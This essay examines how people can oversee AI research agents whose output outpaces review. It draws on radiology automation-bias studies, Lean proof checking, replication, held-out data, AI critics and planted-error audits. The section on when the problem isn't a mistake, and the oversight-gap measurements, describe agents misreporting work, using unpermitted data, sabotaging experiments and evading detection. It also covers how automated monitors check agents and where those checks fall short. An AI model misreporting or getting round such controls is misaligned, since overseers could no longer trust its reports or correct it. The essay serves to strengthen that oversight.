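Reviewing can become the slowest part of research even if it takes no longer than before. If a person needs eight hours to write a program and a colleague needs two to review it, review takes a fifth of the total time. If an agent writes the program in one hour, review takes two thirds, and anyone in a hurry will want to shorten it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

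In October 2026, OpenAI's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each day a researcher worked, up from 3.1 in mid-August. If a researcher spent one hour checking each eight-hour day of agent work, the checking would take almost six hours a day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's update.

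AI companies' internal code is mostly private, so Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects, whose reviews are public. They analysed 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. For each accepted change, they recorded whether a person other than its author had reviewed it and how many comments people had made on specific lines. The middle two rows below are derived from their published figures.

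| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines per reviewed change | 370 | 600 | 770 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Reviewers still look at most changes, but the number of comments per line fell by more than half. This is mostly because changes got longer, since the number of comments on each change fell by only about a quarter.

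This doesn't necessarily mean they understand the code less well. Cleaner code needs fewer comments, and the line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would read line by line. Bodkin and colleagues say the result suggests reduced attention, and propose that independent auditors question researchers about work they have approved.

The figures don't show that AI caused the decline either. The researchers could identify AI-written code only if the tool had left a trace, which it had in about 17% of changes by the second quarter of 2026. Some of the code in the "no AI detected" column must also be AI-written. The comment rate fell in both columns, so something else may have contributed, such as projects outgrowing their supply of reviewers.

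Review was rarest for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, a volume that suggests automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout the study, though, people reviewed 44% in June 2026, so most of the drop comes from other projects. The 42 accounts' share of all accepted changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues didn't check how much of the accounts' code came from AI.

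Companies can also use AI to decide what a person sees. Mint reports that Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of these, or one in 2,000.

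These monitors look for threats and for harmful behaviour that develops gradually. They don't check whether an experiment was sound, so an honest mistake in an agent's statistics gives them no reason to block the agent. The human part of such a check can also be small. People read the 50 transcripts that automated systems rated most urgent, so they depend on those systems to notice the serious cases.

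### Where agents are better than their reviewers

The case that agents surpass people is strongest for narrow problems where someone can measure which answer works better. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tested automated researchers on alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. They report that the agents' best methods beat human ideas, but don't treat this as a direct comparison. Looking only at the best methods also favours the agents, since a supervisor has to deal with the bad ones too.

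Anthropic has compared models with people on a less clearly defined skill, choosing the next step in a research session. Its best model chose a better step than the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. If this is right, a researcher who always insisted on their own next step would usually make the work worse. But it is often unclear until much later which step was better, so the result depends heavily on how Anthropic judged the steps.

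For much routine work, a reviewer could find the errors in any one piece but doesn't have time to check every piece. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. A competent researcher can also rerun a paper's code, but not for dozens of papers a day. The same probably applies to watching training runs and to much ordinary programming.

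People still seem to be better than AI at choosing what to study and judging the finished work. According to the same Russian report, OpenAI's staff rate AI below themselves at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They also say people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers working on safety or the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some working on the initial training had developed ideas together with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

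Researchers have an interest in believing that their judgement is still needed, and Anthropic's comparison seems to be evidence against that belief. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could be better than researchers at choosing the next step within a project but worse at the larger decision of which project to pursue.

A small study offers more direct evidence that people can still judge finished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A newer OpenAI model, tried on one of the papers, did about as well.

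Two papers are too few to establish how often agents' research is poor, and authors who have answered a question themselves may judge a different answer harshly. These authors were also unusually well prepared to review the work because they had spent months on the problem and knew which approaches failed. Someone who supervises 16 agents may be seeing each question for the first time. The study therefore shows that experts can recognise inadequate work by a capable agent, but not that a typical supervisor would.

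One OpenAI researcher who works on initial training claimed to still be better than the models at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

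## Which of the radiology findings carry over to research?

In radiology, people who review a system better than themselves often do worse than the system would alone. This probably carries over to research, but the main explanation, that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, may not. In research, an agent can also exceed its instructions or misreport what it did, which is a problem radiology lacks.

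### Comparing the two settings

| | Radiology | Research | Value of sign-off in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Fixed, such as whether a patient has a collapsed lung | Open-ended | Mixed |
| Cases | Many similar images, so researchers can measure the AI's error rate | A few unlike projects, so the agent's error rate is uncertain | Harder to establish |
| Right answer | A panel or a later test can often supply it | It may come late or never | Lower |
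| Reviewer's ability | Can read the image unaided | May be unable to redo the work | Lower |
| Shared errors | Both readers depend on the same image | The reviewer may see only what the agent reports | Lower |
| Cost of mistakes | Either mistake can harm a patient | Blocking a good result often costs only a repeat, but passing a bad one can mislead later work | Higher |

A supervisor who rejects an agent's experiment still needs a better one, but can send the work back with an objection. The supervisor may also know things about the experiment's purpose that the agent doesn't, just as the radiology AI never received the clinical history. For example, if a team needs a model that runs on a phone and the agent has built one that is far too large, the supervisor can see the problem without being the better programmer.

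The small number of cases makes it hard to tell how readily a supervisor should override. Suppose an agent gets its first 20 projects right. An agent that is wrong 14% of the time would still do this about 5% of the time. So the agent could give six right answers for every wrong one, or several hundred, and the more reliable it is, the more selective the supervisor has to be about overriding it. Even this calculation assumes that the projects were alike.

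Research results are also hard for outsiders to confirm. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them for work in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only for 38% had they released the execution logs or random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) that others need to reproduce a run. A supervisor inside a company can presumably open its agents' logs, but a reproducible result can still be wrong.

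Some fields have a built-in check. A proof assistant, for example, is software that verifies every step of a formal proof, so a mathematician has little reason to overrule it on whether the proof is valid. Physical experiments also provide a check, but someone has to interpret the measurements. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny of how it identified them showed how much its success depended on trustworthy measurement.

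*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested reviewers who could barely do the task themselves. Its 192 online participants received two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned the language model GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Each participant had four questions, and the model had answered three of them correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

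The participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model, which scored 75% by itself. The published results imply that they rejected 38% of the model's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.1. They needed a ratio above 3 to beat the model's own score. They also had some luck, because in 20 of the 72 cases where they rejected a wrong answer, the model had argued for the right one during the conversation. The model is old, but a supervisor who approves work outside their own field may be in a similar position.

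Shared errors could be a bigger problem in research than in radiology, because the supervisor may depend on the agent for the evidence. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a training method that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 64%. If the agent reports only that version, a supervisor can check its graph carefully and still approve the result, so the approval adds almost no evidence that the method works.

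The full record of experiments would reveal the other 19 versions, but only if someone looked at it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents leave extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's.

The best argument for sign-off in research is that mistakes can waste so much time. If blocking a good result adds a day of computing, and passing a bad one wastes months of a team's work, a reviewer can raise many unnecessary objections and still save time overall. However, quick repeats are also an alternative to human judgement. If an agent is right 95% of the time and a wrong result wastes more than 20 times as much time as a repeat takes, an organisation would do better to repeat every result than to accept them all unchecked. This assumes that the repeat catches the errors, which running the same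 code again won't do if the mistake is in the code.

Blocking can also do harm, since delaying the training of a large model can be expensive and nobody may return to a good idea after a supervisor rejects it. Radiologists' treatment choices made it possible to estimate how they weighed false alarms against missed diseases. There seems to be no comparable estimate for research, so an organisation would have to choose its own weighting.

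### The argument that the findings transfer

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that their results may matter for many classification tasks if experts in general underuse new information and overlook overlap between sources. Other experiments suggest that both habits are widespread. In three experiments reported in *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues found that people responded much less to information others had discovered than to equally relevant information they had discovered themselves, even when the experimenter passed the information on perfectly. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people double-count sources that repeat each other.

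A common habit may not appear in every setting, though. Conlon and colleagues compared people's own discoveries with those of others, but a supervisor who has done no analysis has few discoveries of their own to prefer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that how much people discount advice depends on their own knowledge and uncertainty, the adviser's apparent expertise, and the stakes. Researchers have found that some people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, while others prefer an algorithm's advice.

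Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment didn't show the radiologists' bias. After talking to the model, they typically gave its original answer a probability of about 0.81, although it was right only 75% of the time. They slightly overrated the model on average, yet still did worse than the model alone. In a second study by the same team, participants checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

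This suggests that the loss of accuracy can carry over to research even if automation neglect does not. If so, urging supervisors to trust agents more could address the wrong problem, because they would need help recognising which results are wrong.

Double-counting seems more likely to carry over, because supervisors get much of their evidence from the agent. But it may be easier to correct than the radiology experiment suggests. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports that most participants had the mathematical skills to reach the right answer, and that drawing their attention to the overlap had large effects on their beliefs. A supervisor who asks where the evidence came from may notice that the graph, the summary and the recommendation are all based on one run.

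The other part of the argument, that stronger agents make useful overrides harder, is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on how radiologists think. But it still leaves plenty of room for review today. OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October 2026. If 35% of the results awaiting approval were right, and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, a reviewer would need a ratio of only 0.54 for overrides to help. Even random objections would have a ratio of 1. The share of submitted results that are right is probably higher than 35%, because many failures are obvious and nobody would submit them for approval. But sign-off should lose its value at different times for different kinds of research, starting with narrow tasks where agents are already reliable.

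### The argument that they don't transfer

Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to generative AI, which research agents use. A radiologist receives a number from the AI and can't ask about it, while a researcher can question an agent, request another experiment or change the plan. Research also looks more like creation than like reading an X-ray, and Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that people and AI together, compared with whichever was better alone, did significantly better on creation tasks than on decisions.

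Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. Across 171 comparisons, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to 0.20. So the problem persists with generative AI, at least on these tasks, most of which were presumably much simpler than a research project.

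The evidence for a gain on creation tasks remains weak, and the new paper doesn't report one. It reports that people and AI working alone performed about equally well on creation tasks, while AI was clearly better at decisions. If the same is true of research, people may have more to add there than radiologists did, but that wouldn't by itself make them good reviewers.

Signing off a finished result is a decision, even if the work behind it was creative. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested in 2024 that people and AI work together better on creation tasks because people can supply the insight and leave routine parts to the AI. A researcher who chooses the question and has an agent write the code is working this way, unlike one who first sees the project when it needs approval. The creation results therefore support involving people earlier, but provide little evidence about approval at the end.

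Dividing the work looks promising. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI together did better, relative to the stronger of the two working alone, when they handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). However, the analysis tested many features without correcting for multiple tests, and it treats this result as exploratory. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

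In *AutoAnalysis*, people also approved research by AI agents. The agents considered 15,495 papers, selected 420 and extracted the results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and took full responsibility for the conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra extracted the figures, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 checked those from 30 papers and found none wrong. Even with no errors in a sample of 30, nearly 10% of the papers, or about 40 of the 420, could still contain errors. Claude could also make the same mistakes as GPT-6 Astra, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

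A final reason to expect better results in research is that people may know things the agent doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people questioning a language model had beaten both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the participants' own knowledge had probably helped. On factual questions, participants could have achieved some of the gain by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

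That strategy works less well as models learn more. A supervisor's knowledge of a team's aims may stay useful longer than knowledge of facts, because the aims are often unwritten and can change from week to week. But knowing the aims is more helpful for judging whether the work is worth doing than for checking whether a calculation is correct.

### When the problem isn't a mistake

The radiology AI only outputs probabilities. These can be wrong, but the AI can't delete a patient's records or claim to have read a scan it never read. A research agent runs programs, uses data and computing time, and reports on its own work, so it may act outside its instructions or give a false report.

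An agent might reach a correct conclusion but use data that the team had no permission to use, or claim to have repeated an experiment that it ran only once. An accuracy score would count both cases as successes. An agent that follows every instruction and reports its work honestly can also be wrong.

An agent's average accuracy therefore isn't enough to decide whether it may proceed. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI's readings can compare the AI's errors with the radiologist's. An organisation that gives an agent access to its computers also has to know what the agent might do with that access, and whether anyone would find out. It therefore has to control the agent's actions as well as judge its results, and some of those controls have to apply before the agent acts.

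Misreporting also weakens the case for relying on review. The reviewer may catch a fair share of honest mistakes but few misreported results, because the reviewer works from the agent's report. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results, including 40 honest mistakes and 10 misreported results, and each misreported result does 20 times as much harm as an honest mistake because people go on trusting the agent with more important work. The misreported results would then do five times as much harm in total as the honest mistakes.

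| | Number | Caught by the reviewer | Total harm without review | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Misreported results | 10 | 1 | 200 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 21 | 240 | 40 |

In this invented example, the reviewer catches 42% of the bad results but prevents only 17% of the harm. A test that used only honest mistakes would suggest that the reviewer catches half. Misreporting could be much rarer or easier to spot than assumed here, but an organisation can't use an agent's accuracy to find out.

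A false report doesn't prove that the agent intended to deceive. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record incidents in which an agent appears to subvert their research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating an evaluation. The company would then assess whether the agent seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Clearer instructions might prevent a misunderstanding, but they are unlikely to stop an agent working around its controls. The records may also greatly undercount incidents, since some agents could try to avoid detection.

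### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A signature from someone who hasn't understood the work would therefore do little to close the gap.

Better agents could narrow the gap by making fewer mistakes or taking over routine work so people have more time to review. They could also widen it by producing more work than people can follow, using unfamiliar methods, or speeding up research so much that each decision has larger consequences. Having enough skilled reviewers doesn't guarantee oversight, because a company may decide using them costs too much.

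To find out which way the gap is moving, a company would need several measurements. Chan and colleagues propose these among others:

| Measurement | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Defects in agents' work, grouped by how people reviewed it | How many errors get past each kind of review |
| AI alone, people alone and both together on the same research tasks | Whether people improve the result |
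| Tests in which an agent has instructions to sabotage research | How often the company's controls would catch it |
| Real incidents of sabotage or concealment | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
| A list of actions that agents may take without approval | Where nobody checks in advance |

The comparison between AI alone and AI working with people comes closest to the radiology experiment, but it is evidence about oversight only if the people's job is to supervise. If they write half of the code themselves, the team may outperform the AI without anyone catching a mistake.

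Counting defects measures the gap most directly. The company would take random samples of code changes, data analyses and records of training runs. For each, it would note what review the work had received, what defects it had, how serious they were and when somebody found them. Defects are easiest to count in code. Reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and some defects may be found only long after publication. Methods designed to find human errors may also miss some of agents' errors.

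Comparing reviewed changes with unreviewed ones could be misleading if people review only the riskiest work. Suppose 20% of risky changes have a defect before review, and review halves this to 10%. Suppose also that 5% of routine changes have a defect, and nobody reviews them. The reviewed changes would then be twice as likely to have a defect as the others, even though review had worked. Choosing at random which of several similar changes to review would give a fairer comparison.

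Counting defects also misses one of the main dangers found in radiology, which is that reviewers override correct answers. A supervisor who rejected every result would let no defects through and would appear to have closed the gap. To estimate how much correct work its reviewers reject, a company would also have to recheck a random sample of what they blocked.

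## What can a less capable reviewer still check?

Long before research agents existed, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem of supervising a better decision-maker in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers hand control of a plant to a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. But the computer decides faster, takes more into account and applies more precise criteria, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge "at some meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. Even this is doubtful if the computer makes the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge concludes that the operator has an impossible task.

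Bainbridge adds that if a person must follow the details, the computer has to make decisions using methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if these are less efficient. This gives up part of the reason for using the computer.

Some of this argument doesn't apply to research. A plant operator may have only seconds to decide, while a research supervisor can often take a week over a result before anyone relies on it. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding the two factors of 8,633 takes longer. A reviewer who couldn't have done an agent's work may still be able to check it if the work is easier to check than to do.

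### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof is the clearest example. A mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and its proof as code for a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step. Finding the proof may take great skill, but checking it is mechanical and works the same way no matter who wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 mathematical problems. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

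OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problem, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

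A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, so the main worry is the manuscripts without a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Reviewing these manuscripts still depends on experts reading them, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant and found only one that had been checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician reported that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

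A company's confidence is a poor substitute for either kind of check. In February 2026 OpenAI released its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such attempts are hard to verify without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

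Lean also protects readers from a problem with most other research, where they see only the successes. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Suppose the model solves 400 of them and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the other 3,600. It would then present 436 proofs, of which 36, or about one in 12, would be wrong. Checking them all in Lean would remove those 36, however many problems the model had failed to solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, which would help readers judge the results that have no Lean proof.

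### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean guarantees only the theorem as written in Lean. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such numbers. Similarly, if an agent's definitions accidentally exclude everything the theorem is supposed to be about, Lean will accept a proof of a statement that applies to nothing. A reviewer has to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what the manuscript claims, and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. This is usually far less work than following the proof, but it requires knowledge of the field.

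An AI's misunderstanding could also survive the translation into Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes ten earlier results that OpenAI published in August 2026, in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof. The model that found the results also formalised them, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Lean checks the individual steps regardless, but a model that had misread a problem could repeat the misreading when it wrote the formal statement.

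A valid Lean proof can also differ from the proof people are reading. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but a mathematician who reads the written proof learns an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

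Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish whether the result is new or important. Scientific American reports that one result from OpenAI's Astra model was less novel than it first appeared, because the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research agents and found that only 38% came with any description of how someone had checked for novelty.

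These limits are small compared with having no check at all. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, but withheld its 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, so mathematicians outside the committee can't check it until then.

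### Repeating the work

Few research claims can be stated as theorems, but a reviewer who can't fully follow an experiment can still have someone repeat it. What the reviewer learns depends on which parts of the experiment are changed the second time.

| What changes | Errors this can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: same code, same data | Invented or miscopied numbers | Bugs, lucky results |
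| The random choices in the program | Results that depended on one lucky run | Bugs, flawed data |
| The code, rewritten from a description | Programming mistakes | A badly designed experiment |
| The data | Results that held only for the original data | A faulty measurement used both times |

Rerunning the same code requires the least skill and reveals the least. Agents can do much of it, as their success on CORE-Bench suggests. Ding and colleagues identified nine closed-loop systems, which use the outcome of one experiment to choose the next. Seven only reran experiments mechanically, and an eighth had a check that nobody outside the project had confirmed. The ninth, the only one with external validation, predates agents built on language models.

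Rewriting the code is more informative, but if the same model writes both versions, it may misread the description the same way twice, so that both programs give the same wrong answer.

### Data the agent never saw

A supervisor can also hold back some data and use it to test the finished method. In the earlier example, an agent tried 20 versions of a useless training method and had a 64% chance of finding at least one that looked good by luck. If the supervisor then tests the best version once on data the agent has never seen, it has a 5% chance of looking good again. The chance of the useless method passing both tests is about 3%. The supervisor doesn't need to understand the method or even know how many versions the agent tried.

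This protection is lost if the agent can submit all 20 versions and learn each score, because the chance of a false success on the new data is then 64% again. The supervisor therefore has to limit the number of attempts and store the data where the agent can't reach it.

A small test may also miss a real improvement. If a model is right on about 80% of cases, its measured accuracy on 100 cases will typically be off by about four percentage points, which is larger than many useful improvements. And a test measures only what its cases cover. A model that does well on unseen English questions may still fail in Spanish, and someone has to decide whether that matters.

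### Critics and debates

Another AI can read far more of an agent's work than a supervisor can. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It found more bugs than people paid to review the same kind of code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

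A critic makes the reviewer's job easier by narrowing what there is to check. Finding any mistake in 1,000 lines of code is hard, but it's easy to test a claim that the program crashes when a list is empty. By running that test, the reviewer can dismiss a false report without being the better programmer. The reviewer still can't easily notice what the critic missed, and the mammography readers showed the same weakness with cancers the AI hadn't marked.

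In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a less informed judge chooses between them. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

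That is a large gain, but the judges could have understood the text if they had been given it. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had information they lacked, but results were mixed when both had the same information. So debate might help a supervisor who hasn't had time to read an agent's logs. There is weaker evidence that it would help one who has read everything and still can't follow it. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

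### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Giving a reviewer evidence to inspect seems safer than giving them an answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and colleagues (2025) had people fact-check claims in AI-written text with different kinds of help from another AI. People relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found.

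An AI's verdict is a second opinion that the reviewer has to weigh, and people weigh second opinions badly, as the radiology findings suggest. Evidence lets reviewers form their own opinion, although radiologists gained little from seeing similar cases alongside an AI's diagnosis.

Fact-checking is also a favourable test for reviewers, because the evidence exists independently of the AI that wrote the claim. When an agent does research, it produces the logs and graphs that reviewers check, and an assistant that selects the relevant parts can leave out the one that matters. Reviewers should at least be able to open the full record themselves.

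Jain and colleagues also found that choosing between the AI's rating and a person's based on the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. This agrees with the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which delegation did best.

### Automated paper reviewers

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built an AI that carries out machine-learning projects and writes them up, along with an automated reviewer that judges the papers. The reviewer writes five reviews of a paper, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

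They tested it on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and scored it by how well it matched the conference's decisions. For comparison, they used a 2021 experiment from another conference that measured how well human reviewers agreed with each other. The last column covers papers published too late for the model to have seen in training.

| | Human reviewers | Automated, 2017–2024 papers | Automated, 2025 papers |
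|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The human and automated reviewers have similar balanced accuracy, but they make opposite mistakes. The people rejected half of the good papers, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the bad ones. Someone who wanted to keep unsound work from being published would prefer the human pattern. The comparison is rough because the people and the automated reviewer judged different papers.

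A judgment that matches a conference's decision can still be wrong, because conference reviewers mostly read the manuscript and rarely rerun the experiments. Yamada and colleagues report that their paper-writing system sometimes implements a paper's central idea incorrectly or cites other papers inaccurately, and the manuscript alone may not reveal either error. They submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the usual threshold for acceptance, but their own team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

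Automated reviews may still help people decide what to read first. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, studied a system that wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours. They built a display that groups the weaknesses found in 103 of these papers and points people to the papers that deserve a closer look. But the scores and criticisms come from an automated reviewer, so the display can't show a flaw that the reviewer missed.

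### Does the helper share the agent's errors?

An AI helper's value depends on whether it misses the same errors as the agent. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results, 50 of them wrong, and an AI critic catches 60% of the errors it can detect and never objects to a right result. The critic will catch 30 errors if it can detect all 50, and fewer if it shares some of the agent's blind spots.

| | Errors caught | Errors left | Chance that a result the critic passes is right |
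|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0 | 50 | 95.0% |
| Critic can see all 50 errors | 30 | 20 | 97.9% |
| Critic shares 30 of the 50 errors | 12 | 38 | 96.2% |

The critic's approval is worth less than half as much in the last row as in the row above. A reviewer who treats the critic as an independent second opinion will be too confident.

Pal and Mueller warn that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors of the systems they judge, but they didn't measure this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same errors. In one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. The models were answering test questions, not reviewing research, but the results suggest that getting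 an automated reviewer from another company won't make it independent of the system it judges.

An organisation can estimate the overlap by collecting mistakes its own agents have made that people or later experiments exposed, then counting how many each candidate critic catches. The best critic would be the one that adds the most to the existing checks, which may not be the most accurate model.

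### Planting errors to test the reviewer

A manager who can't judge the research can also track whether reviewers catch errors. The simplest way is to plant some results known to be wrong among those awaiting approval and count how many the reviewer rejects.

Bainbridge warns that making a computer fail more often would keep operators alert, but they would stop trusting it. Planting errors for reviewers to find is similar, but it doesn't make the agent itself any worse, and the organisation removes the errors before anyone relies on the results. If reviewers see too many, though, they may start rejecting good work as well.

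Planting few errors reduces this problem. Adding 20 planted errors to 1,000 results that already contain 50 real ones raises the share of wrong results only from 5% to about 7%. After ten such batches, the organisation would have 200 planted errors, enough to measure the reviewer's catch rate to within about seven percentage points if that rate is around 50%.

The planted errors must resemble real ones. An unsuitable comparison group is harder to plant and to spot than a missing file. Real mistakes that took people a long time to find make better test material, provided the reviewer hasn't heard about them. The test must also include results known to be right, to measure how much good work the reviewer rejects.

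### Do the approvals mean anything?

Records of past approvals can show what a less capable reviewer can still check, but only if somebody compares them with what turned out to be true. Bainbridge notes that requiring operators to keep a log is a classic way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a complete list of signatures might not show whether reviewers checked what they signed.

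Suppose two supervisors each review 200 results, approve 180 and reject 20, and the organisation later repeats all the results to see which hold up.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved results that were wrong | 18 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Rejected results that were wrong | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Wrong results rejected (h) | 14% | 40% |
| Right results rejected (f) | 9.5% | 4.7% |
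| h/f | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Bar, if both mistakes are equally bad | 8.5 | 5.7 |

The two supervisors approve the same share of results, and the results they approve are equally reliable. Only the rejected results show that B can tell good work from bad and that A is doing little better than guessing. An organisation that checked only the results it released would never discover this difference, but it could by repeating a random sample of both the approved and the rejected results.

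### Questioning the people who approved the work

Planted errors test whether a reviewer can spot a bad result. Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which tests whether anyone understands the work at all. An independent auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people who directed it and accepted its results. The research could be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains a model, and it might involve hundreds of agent runs.

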